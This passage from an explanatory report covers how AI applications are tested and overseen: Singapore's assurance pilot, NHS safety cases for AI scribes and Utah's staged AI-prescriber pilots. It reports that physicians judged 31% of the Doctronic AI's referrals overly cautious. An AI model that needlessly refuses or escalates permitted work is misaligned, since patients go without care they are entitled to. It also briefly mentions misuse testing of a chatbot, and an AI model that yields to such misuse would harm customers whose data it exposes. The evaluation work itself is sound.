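The case study lists proposed improvements but no change to the system in use. SoftServe suggested giving each fact a confidence score, so that doubtful cases go to a person, and a quotation from the source, so that the person can check it immediately. Continuous checking would be harder, because the hospital's AI platform doesn't support it and staff would have to take extra steps.

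### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

FinMate helps staff at financial institutions investigate alerts about possible money laundering. One part writes a narrative of the case, and a chatbot answers the investigator's questions. Its developer, Tookitaki, worried most that an inaccurate narrative could lead to a wrong decision and that an investigator could misuse the chatbot, for instance to look up another customer's data or to get tips on closing alerts automatically.

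The testing firm, Resaro, had no client data, so it created artificial alerts with known facts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes 400 tests of the narratives: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate faults such as typing errors and negative ages. Resaro tested the chatbot with 300 questions, some of them attempts at misuse. A language model helped to extract facts from FinMate's answers, and software compared these with the known facts.

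Resaro measured precision and recall for the facts in each narrative. If an alert contains ten facts and the narrative states nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 89% (8 of 9) and recall is 80% (8 of 10). Measuring both distinguishes invented facts from omitted ones, and an omitted transaction could matter more to an investigator than a misspelt name.

Neither figure shows how FinMate should handle faulty data. A narrative that gives a customer's age as −4 may match its source perfectly and still be wrong. Resaro advised giving the system explicit instructions for such anomalies. It also advised developers to build in detailed logs from the start, because outside testers need them.

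The work took about 150 hours of staff time and cost roughly 290 Singapore dollars in computing. Resaro writes in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that its testing helped confirm that FinMate's controls were "airtight", but the test was too small to show that. Even if all 300 questions had been attempts at misuse and FinMate had refused every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and a dishonest employee can make repeated attempts.

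Tookitaki's chief executive said the work had improved the company's testing and made the product more resilient, but named no specific change. The tests ran in Tookitaki's own test environment, so a bank that buys FinMate would still need to find out how it handles the bank's data and whether investigators notice when a narrative is wrong.

### Choosing the risks and finding the data

Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testing firms, told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests was easy but knowing which to run and how to interpret them was hard. Some teams started from a long list of known AI risks and rated each one. Others first asked what could hurt the deployer and the people affected. Starting from a list is easier to defend to a regulator, but starting from possible harms is often faster and can reveal local concerns. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public bodies and utilities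 in Malaysia, chose to test for content that might offend the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

Even a standard metric can have more than one definition. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports every statement, or only that it contradicts none. Suppose the landlord's assistant drafts a reply promising a repair within five days, but the repairs policy gives no time limit. The draft would fail under the first definition but pass under the second.

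Thirteen of the 17 teams struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Past records usually need experts to label them, and a new application may have no records at all. Many testers therefore had AI write the test cases. For a road-safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a model write questions from the document the chatbot uses to answer them. Such questions will nearly always have an answer in the document, but the public will also ask questions that don't. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI instead invented types of user and generated questions that each might ask.

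Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is far too few to find rare failures. If a system fails 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A guest article in the main report, by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, gives the number as about 10,000, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on the pilot, repeats that figure. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is only 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

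### How well automated graders match people

Automated graders were one of the two most common ways to score the pilot's tests. The main report gives the number of users as 14 in its text but 13 in its table. Most testers checked the graders against human judgement, but the report gives no figures for how closely the two matched.

Westminster City Council in London has published some. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a database design that keeps an organisation's AI conversations, settings and grades together, so graders are easy to compare. The researchers tried it on a chatbot that answers questions from the council's website and that only staff had used so far. Two people and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, independently scored the same 118 conversations. The table gives the two people's agreement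 as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Quality | Agreement between the two people | Automated grader compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, relevance, refusals, safety of users' messages | 0.97 or higher | No clear difference |
| Fluency | 0.72 | No clear difference |
| Safety of the chatbot's messages | About 0.65 | No clear difference |
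| Conciseness | About 0.65 | Grader scored lower |

For the six qualities without a clear difference, the data were 4 to 14 times more likely if people and the grader scored alike than if they didn't. On conciseness, the grader's odds of giving a higher rating were about a sixth of the human graders' odds. An organisation therefore has to check a grader on each quality separately.

The council then had the model grade all 865 conversations. The model graded 98.6% as safe, clearly above the council's 95% threshold. The 118 conversations had been too few to show whether the share of safe conversations was above that threshold. Knights and colleagues advise others to follow the same order, calibrating the grader on a small human-graded sample before using it at scale.

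The advice is sensible, but the calibration was weak on safety. The analysis compared people's typical scores with the model's, which can match even if the two disagree about individual conversations. If people flagged two conversations as unsafe and the model flagged two different ones, their safety rates would be identical even though the model had missed both unsafe conversations. At a safety rate of 98.6%, a sample of 118 would contain only about two unsafe conversations, too few to show much about whether the model recognises them. The council could test this by adding known unsafe answers, while keeping a random sample for the statistical correction that Ali and colleagues adopt.

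The sample may also have been unusual. The model scored conciseness below the council's threshold in the 118 conversations but above it in the full set.

Another Westminster test shows that overall agreement with a human analyst can overstate how well a model finds something rare. Eight models read 721 survey responses and marked which of 23 themes each response mentioned. GPT-4o-mini, the council's preferred choice, matched the analyst on 86.5% of the decisions, largely because most themes were absent from most responses. Its score for finding themes that were present, which combines precision and recall, was 38%. Overall agreement can also overstate how well an automated grader finds rare defects.

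### From the pilot to the Sandbox and the Starter Kit

On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing takes up to three months and ends with a case study. The foundation says that taking part brings no regulatory approval. It accepts only applications that add to its knowledge, so the case studies are not a representative sample of AI in use.

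By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The newer applications include an AI agent for hiring and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about treatment and doses.

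The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines based on this experience. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented in a public consultation. The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. An organisation picks the risks that matter for its application, sets thresholds, tests the outputs and components, and decides whether the results are good enough.

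The kit sets no universal threshold. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. In other areas, an organisation can compare the application with human performance, similar products or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe responses by default but calls for an investigation after even one failure on a high-stakes question.

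IMDA wants organisations to set thresholds before testing, but allows them to lower a threshold afterwards with proper justification, such as having added a safeguard. This is reasonable if someone also tests the safeguard, but otherwise an organisation could easily lower the threshold to pass a test it had failed.

The suggested sample sizes are at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A system that passes all 50 prompts could still make errors fairly often, so the minimum is better suited to a first look than to approving a risky use.

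In October 2026 IMDA added a separate kit for testing AI agents, which can act with little supervision. The kit covers how an agent reached its result, including which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026).

### How independent is an outside tester?

A firm that didn't build a system has less reason to overlook its faults. But the deployer chooses the tester through commercial discussions, and a tester that wants more work has a reason to avoid awkward questions. In the pilot, each deployer also named the risks that mattered most to it, and the teams had time to test only some of them, so a system could do well on every test while a serious risk went untested.

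Resaro says nobody can judge quality without knowing who the users are, what they need to do and what is good enough for them. The deployer usually knows this best. An outsider might not realise, for instance, that the polyp count matters more than the wording of a summary. But a tester can learn from the deployer and still insist on testing a risk the deployer would rather leave out.

Other participants want common standards. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records the goal of two testers reaching the same result on the same system. The pilot provides little evidence on whether testers can do this. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but they ran different tests. PRISM Eval attacked it with hostile prompts, while Guardrails AI simulated a range of realistic users. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise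 Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testing firms prove their competence, independence and consistency. In October 2026, the foundation accredited its first five firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation recognises specific testing skills and does not mean that a firm can test every kind of system.

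The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical competence, track record, finances, capacity and whether a firm can do what it advertises. They don't cover who should set a test's scope or how a firm should handle pressure from a paying client. The foundation also warns that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the system, and that the organisation buying the test is still responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Case studies would be more useful to outsiders if they included the scores and every high-priority risk that nobody tested.

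## English hospitals write a safety case for AI note-taking

NHS England, which leads the health service in England, expects a hospital that wants to use AI to write clinical notes to list the ways the tool could harm a patient. The hospital then has to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. In Singapore, by contrast, a serious risk could go untested and the published case study would not show it.

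The tool is an ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note and often a letter to the patient or GP. Unlike some of the caseworkers who read asylum summaries, the clinician who corrects and approves the draft was present at the conversation. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use in England. More will follow, because the NHS planning framework directs organisations to adopt the technology "at pace". NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a study in which scribes shortened appointments by 8.2% and gave clinicians 23.5% more time in direct contact with patients.

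### What NHS England asks for before adoption

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, asks a hospital or GP practice to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer
- write a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan, and obtain the supplier's own safety documents
- assess the risks to patients' data
- connect the scribe to the patient record, so that staff don't paste a note into the wrong file
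- train staff, and have them approve every output before anyone acts on it
- collect monitoring data independently of the supplier

A pilot doesn't suspend these duties, and it may last four months at most.

Since January 2026 NHS England has also published a registry of suppliers that certify themselves. It checks only that their submissions are complete, so a listing is not evidence that a scribe is accurate. NHS England had planned to publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026, but in May it was still promising examples in 2026 or 2027.

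The biggest change this year concerns whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device. Version 3 of the guidance treats a scribe that summarises with generative AI as a likely medical device. On 29 July the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, took the opposite view. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises for a clinician to review is not a device. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. It also becomes one if the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the software is identical.

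The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that responsibility now falls on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint, that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Even when a scribe counts as a medical device, it needs certification by an approved body only if it is in class IIa or above. For most scribes, the hospital's own safety case is now the main check before use.

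### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case covers one use of a system in one setting. East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) defines it as a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For example, a hospital might claim that the risk is acceptable when its heart specialists use a particular version of a scribe to draft letters to GPs.

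The argument breaks this claim into smaller, checkable ones. One might be that a letter with a missing drug dose will rarely reach a GP, because software flags the gap and the doctor reads the draft. Each reason needs its own evidence. A test of the software supports the first reason but not the second, and a training certificate shows only that the doctor attended a course, not that they read the drafts.

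Two NHS standards divide the work between the manufacturer and the hospital. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer analyses the product's hazards and gives the hospital its findings, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes. Under DCB0160, the hospital has to assess the product as its own staff will use it. For example, the manufacturer may list a missing dose as a hazard and name the doctor's review as the control. The hospital then has to find out whether doctors in a particular clinic read their drafts properly when patients are waiting, because the manufacturer can't know this.

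Both keep a hazard log, a table with a row for each way the system could contribute to harm. Each row lists the causes, the possible effect on a patient, the controls, and ratings for severity and likelihood. NHS logs commonly rate severity in five steps from minor to catastrophic, and likelihood in five steps from very low to very high. A grid then converts the two ratings into a risk score from 1 to 5.

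The clinical safety officer reviews the log and signs off that clinicians can use the system safely. The officer must currently be a registered health or care professional. In East London the officer also sits on a board that reviews changes to the system, the safety case and any safety events, so the job continues after launch.

### A missing dose in the hazard log

All the figures and ratings in this example are invented. A hospital's heart clinics hold 10,000 consultations a year in which the doctor changes a dose. In one of them, the doctor raises a patient's furosemide, which removes excess fluid, from 40 mg to 80 mg a day. The draft letter says "furosemide increased" but omits the new dose. The doctor signs it, the GP keeps prescribing 40 mg, and three weeks later the patient is back in hospital, struggling to breathe.

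The hospital starts with the causes, because each may need a different control:

- **The scribe mishears.** Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* blamed accents, unclear audio and less common drug names for errors in their own drafts.
- **The model drops the dose.** It is in the transcript but not in the summary.
- **Nobody says the dose aloud.** The doctor types it into the prescribing system, or the patient holds up the box.
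- **An interpreter leaves it out.** In simulated visits, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on nine omissions by interpreters. One scribe carried six of them into the note and the other carried seven.

The hospital rates the severity as considerable, because the patient needs treatment but should recover. To estimate likelihood, it compares 1,000 drafts from a pilot with the recordings and finds that 20 omit a dose change. At that rate, 2% (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%), about 200 drafts a year would omit one. Its doctors guess that one in 20 of these would harm the patient if nobody noticed, or ten patients a year. The hospital has defined "medium" likelihood as 2 to 20 harmed patients a year and "low" as fewer than 2.

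It then adds two controls, software that flags drugs with no dose and a check by doctors. Of the 200 drafts, 150 name the drug but not its dose. In a test on 200 altered drafts, the software caught 90%, so it would miss 15 of the 150. It would also miss the other 50, which don't mention the drug at all. That leaves 65 for the doctors to catch. In a trial, doctors found 30 of 50 planted errors (60%), so about 26 letters a year would still go out without the dose.

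| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Letters without the dose each year | 200 | 26 |
| Patients harmed each year | 10 | 1.3 |
| Severity | Considerable | Considerable |
| Likelihood | Medium | Low |
| Risk score | 3 | 2 |

Severity stays the same because the controls make the error rarer but no less harmful. The hospital also sends patients a copy of the letter. Some patients would notice that something was missing, but the hospital doesn't know how many, so it doesn't count the letter as reducing the risk.

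On the hospital's grid, a 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical, and a 2 is acceptable if the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit. The safety officer could sign off the 2, but it relies on a test in which every planted error was a missing dose next to a named drug. A drug missing from the letter altogether is probably harder to notice. If doctors catch only 20% of those cases, 46 uncorrected letters go out, 2.3 patients come to harm and the score returns to 3.

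Before signing, the officer could repeat the trial with whole drugs removed. It may be better to copy doses straight from the prescribing system into the letter, which would work even when nobody says the dose aloud. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to reduce risk by design before relying on warnings. Copying doses would need its own row in the log, since the system could copy last month's dose.

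The "before" figures depend on how the hospital interprets the NHS template. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the standards, describes wide differences in how people interpret the template's terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". If this hospital counted the doctor's usual review as an existing control, it would start from 80 letters and four harmed patients, with the same scribe and the same doctors. A large fall between the columns may therefore only reflect what the hospital chose to count as an existing control.

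### Published error rates

A hospital without time to check 1,000 drafts might use an error rate from published research, but those rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

*One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which included recorded UK GP appointments, US clinic visits and scripted scenarios. The scribes produced 565 notes, in which repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors. Two AI models were told to refute as many of the 5,898 important ones as they defensibly could, and 618 remained. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure. The notes were drafts that no clinician had yet reviewed.

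Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, against 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Counting notes instead of errors gave much closer results, with omissions in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the one earlier study that counted the same way. So a hospital that uses a published rate also has to use the definition behind it. The AI panel may also have dismissed some real errors, which would make the lower figures underestimates.

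Error rates look lower when measured per sentence than per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences written by an AI scribe and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. If omissions occurred independently at that rate, about half of all 20-sentence notes would have at least one. This evaluation also counted errors in the AI's output before any correction by clinicians.

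*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. More than 80% of the AI-generated notes had no significant errors, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% had no serious ones. One of the errors was a wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. These figures also describe the drafts before clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. If those notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes would have had a serious error and no edits. The true share could be lower, since a clinician who spots an error will usually correct it, but some edited notes may also have kept a serious error.

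*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a narrower test that is more useful for assessing the dose hazard. It used simulated medication histories to test an AI scribe with a camera. Compared with a human scribe's record, the AI scribe got 46 of 2,160 details (2%) wrong. Ten were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including eight about a drug's strength or form. In one of these, the scribe recorded 145 mg as 160 mg. The hospital's flag for missing doses would not catch that error, because the record does contain a dose.

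Human notes have errors too, so a fair assessment compares AI notes with human ones. The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of standardised visits. The AI notes were consistently worse, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, and the researchers recommended using AI scribes only for drafts that a clinician edits.

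Evidence about signed notes consists mostly of individual cases. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, began its research after patients reported errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient's result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Clinicians missed these errors, but nobody knows how many others they missed, so we can't calculate an error rate from these cases.

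### When the hospital has already decided

The main objection to safety cases is that the author starts with the conclusion. Someone who has to show that a scribe is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when the document seems complete. NHS hospitals have orders to adopt scribes quickly, and some will have chosen a product before anyone starts the hazard log. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) warn in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that healthcare leaders are adopting digital tools enthusiastically without governing them adequately.

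The likelihood ratings make this easier. In the dose example, the figure of one harmful missing dose in 20 is a guess. If the true figure is one in ten, 2.6 patients come to harm each year and the rating changes from "low" to "medium". A team that needs a 2 can get it by guessing slightly lower, and the finished log will show "low" but not the guess behind it.

Outside checks are weak as well. In 2025, focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers met for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They found that the ways of enforcing the standards were insufficient and that the standards did not cover artificial intelligence. In the consultation that followed, NHS England noted that safety officers' skills and support vary between organisations. It also called the standards mandatory, but for now health bodies only have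 to "have regard" to them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which NHS England expects to use when it revises the standards. The consultation closed in September 2026.

One response is to have someone with no stake in the launch look for flaws in the argument. A good challenger would soon ask whether the planted errors included drugs missing from the notes. Hospitals already have to seek assurance from their regional NHS bodies before a pilot, and those bodies could provide the challenge if they have people with the time and skills. The challenger needs the power to delay the launch, because otherwise the hospital can ignore the criticism.

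The author can also include the evidence against the claim, respond to each piece of it, and state in advance which result would lead them to withdraw the claim. For a scribe, that evidence is the unedited notes at Davis, the 20 planted errors that doctors missed and Healthwatch's migraine case. A determined author could still explain all of it away, but the safety officer would be able to see the evidence.

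The hospital can use incidents to correct its ratings after launch, but only if someone notices them. Healthwatch warns that errors may stay in a record unless the patient catches them, and a patient can't easily report an instruction that never reached the letter. The hospital should therefore also compare a random sample of signed letters with the recordings. If its estimate of 26 bad letters in 10,000 is right, a sample of 500 should include one or two, and the chance of finding six or more is only about 0.2%. If it does find that many, it should raise the rating and look for the cause. It needs to keep the recordings long enough for this check, because without them nobody can tell a dropped dose from one that the doctor never mentioned.

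The supplier can also change the model after the hospital has signed the contract. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and address new risks, including when the AI model is updated. After an update, the hospital would need to check new drafts.

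## Utah loosens supervision of an AI prescriber in stages

NHS England expects a clinician to approve every note that an AI scribe drafts. In Utah, a company can gradually earn an exemption from a similar requirement. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health assess patients' acne and issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later.

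An AI prescriber would normally break Utah's licensing laws. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The relief lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### The acne pilot

Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must refuse a patient or pass the case to a physician when it meets a "hard stop", such as a patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

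Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter version, in which two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. Nolla can apply for the next stage only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

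Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The company also files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports, and the office can end the pilot at any time for any reason. But Nolla can't report an adverse event it hasn't heard about, and a patient whose face swells up may go to a local clinic and never tell the company.

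The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. In May the office reviewed the terms of Doctronic, the company in an earlier pilot, and found a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the claim and lifting the cap for prescription renewals.

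Companies must also carry malpractice cover for the AI or insure themselves, and every prescription is issued under a physician's licence. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts have not worked out whether a company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### The earlier pilot for renewals

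Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health before it approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

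The review quotas come from the company's own proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025.

| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Drugs | A short list of skin treatments | 192 at the start |
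| Physician approves beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. These results are impressive, but the study covers a different task. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat doesn't show whether the AI would notice that a patient's kidneys can no longer cope with a drug they have taken for years.

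The first five months of the pilot provided more relevant evidence. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

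### What each stage can show

Physicians who approve prescriptions beforehand can find errors visible in the case file, such as a cream the patient is allergic to. This protects patients but provides no evidence about what happens when nobody checks. When physicians review prescriptions afterwards, a patient may already be using the cream by the time they spot the mistake, so the pilot can begin to show how much harm mistakes do.

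The formula for error-free tests has a more general version that allows for a few errors. If physicians find k errors in n patients, the true error rate could still be as high as the rate p at which they would have only a 5% chance of finding k or fewer:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

| Errors found | Upper limit after 100 patients | Upper limit after 500 patients |
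|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 2.1% |

An AI that agrees with physicians on exactly 95 of the first 100 patients would therefore reach 95%, although its true agreement rate could be about 90%.

Hard stops need to be counted separately. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, and the AI catches all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. Nolla could test the rules on thousands of invented patients before launch, but those tests wouldn't help with a real patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

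A rare severe reaction would probably not appear in either stage. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in 5,000 has such a reaction. The chance of seeing none would be 98% among the first 100 patients and 90% among the first 500. The pilot would need about 15,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, reviewing prescriptions may not reveal the problem, because a severe reaction can follow a correct prescription. Nolla would have to follow up its patients and compare them with patients whose physicians prescribed the same creams.

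Later sampling is better at detecting a large rise in the error rate than at finding individual mistakes. A 10% sample misses any given bad prescription nine times out of ten. If Nolla treats 1,000 patients a month and physicians check 100 of them, the sample would contain four or more errors 74% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 2% of the time at a 1% error rate. Four errors would therefore be a sensible trigger for reviewing every prescription again if the error rate had previously been 1%.

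### Agreement with a physician is not a good outcome

Doctronic's agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. The first physician agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. Under the 95% standard that the state describes for the acne pilot, Doctronic would fail on the first physician's verdict and pass on the combined one. The combined figure could not be lower, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. Reviewing the approvals too might have revealed mistakes that the first physician missed.

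The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, a physician might approve a blood pressure drug that was making the patient faint, and the case would count as an agreement.

According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair standard for judgement calls, but it doesn't show whether patients' blood pressure stayed under control or whether they ended up in hospital. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had scheduled most outcome measurements for later stages.

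Changes to the AI could also make the early results outdated. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some referrals too cautious. Those referrals made up about 9% of all cases (31% of 28%). Tuning would turn some of them into approvals, and the physicians' agreement with the old version's approvals is weak evidence that they would agree with the new ones.

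### A short list of drugs can replace some evidence

Restricting which drugs the AI can prescribe limits the harm an error can do, so the state can accept a higher error rate and needs fewer patients to confirm that the rate is low enough. Let H be the harm from the worst plausible error and L the average harm per patient that the state will accept. If the error rate is below L/H, average harm stays below L even if every error is as bad as the worst one. To show that the rate is below L/H, the state needs about 3H/L patients without an error.

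For example, suppose a rash that clears up in a week scores 1, a hospital stay scores 100, and the state accepts an average score of 0.03 per patient. The state then needs 100 patients if a rash is the worst that can happen, and 10,000 if an error can put someone in hospital. Utah keeps isotretinoin off the list of drugs the AI can prescribe, so it can learn much more from its first 100 patients than it otherwise could.

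The argument depends on estimating the worst harm correctly. The list limits the harm from prescribing the wrong cream, but not from treating the wrong condition. A patient whose rash isn't acne may spend weeks using a harmless cream while the real disease gets worse.

The renewal pilot relies on the same argument with a much longer list of drugs. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy advised against requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which the record would matter most. The list supposedly excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memo proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, which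 the state has since done. Several outside clinicians had reviewed the list before launch, so even a careful review can leave risky drugs on it.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. They added that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians also had "significant concerns", and that a physician at the consumer group Public Citizen called the programme "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice".

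The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. This was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it didn't answer the objection to the later stages, when renewals no longer need a physician's approval first. The office has since set up a working group with the board, which now sees proposals before they are approved.

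The state argues more broadly that nobody can learn how safe AI renewals are without trying them. Ordinary care is also less thorough than the board's letter suggests. The memo points out that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill from their own records, and that busy clinics often approve renewals in batches with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of medication can also be harmed, as Doctronic argues too. But the memo concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see the patient.

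### Where the quotas came from

The Doctronic agreement gives no calculation for the figures of 250 and 1,000 patients. It lists what the company will measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. The state's published answers about the acne pilot include a pass mark of 95%, but don't explain why that rate is good enough or how many cases are needed to establish it.

The larger quota for renewals makes sense because the drugs are riskier, but 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of only 1.3 patients per drug. If 12 of the 250 took a blood thinner and physicians found no errors among them, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. The state later fixed much of this problem by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the next stage. If physicians find no errors in a group's 250 prescriptions,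 its true error rate could be as high as only 1.2%. The office must still approve the move.

A calculation would start from the error rate the state is willing to accept. If that were 1% for acne prescriptions, physicians would have to review about 300 without finding an error before Nolla could start sending such prescriptions out unreviewed. If they found one error, they would have to review about 470 in total.

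## What US and EU rules require before a high-stakes use begins

Utah tells Nolla how many patients physicians must check before supervision loosens. The main rules for high-stakes AI in the US federal government and the EU contain no such numbers. They require organisations to assess a use before it begins, but largely let them decide how good the results must be.

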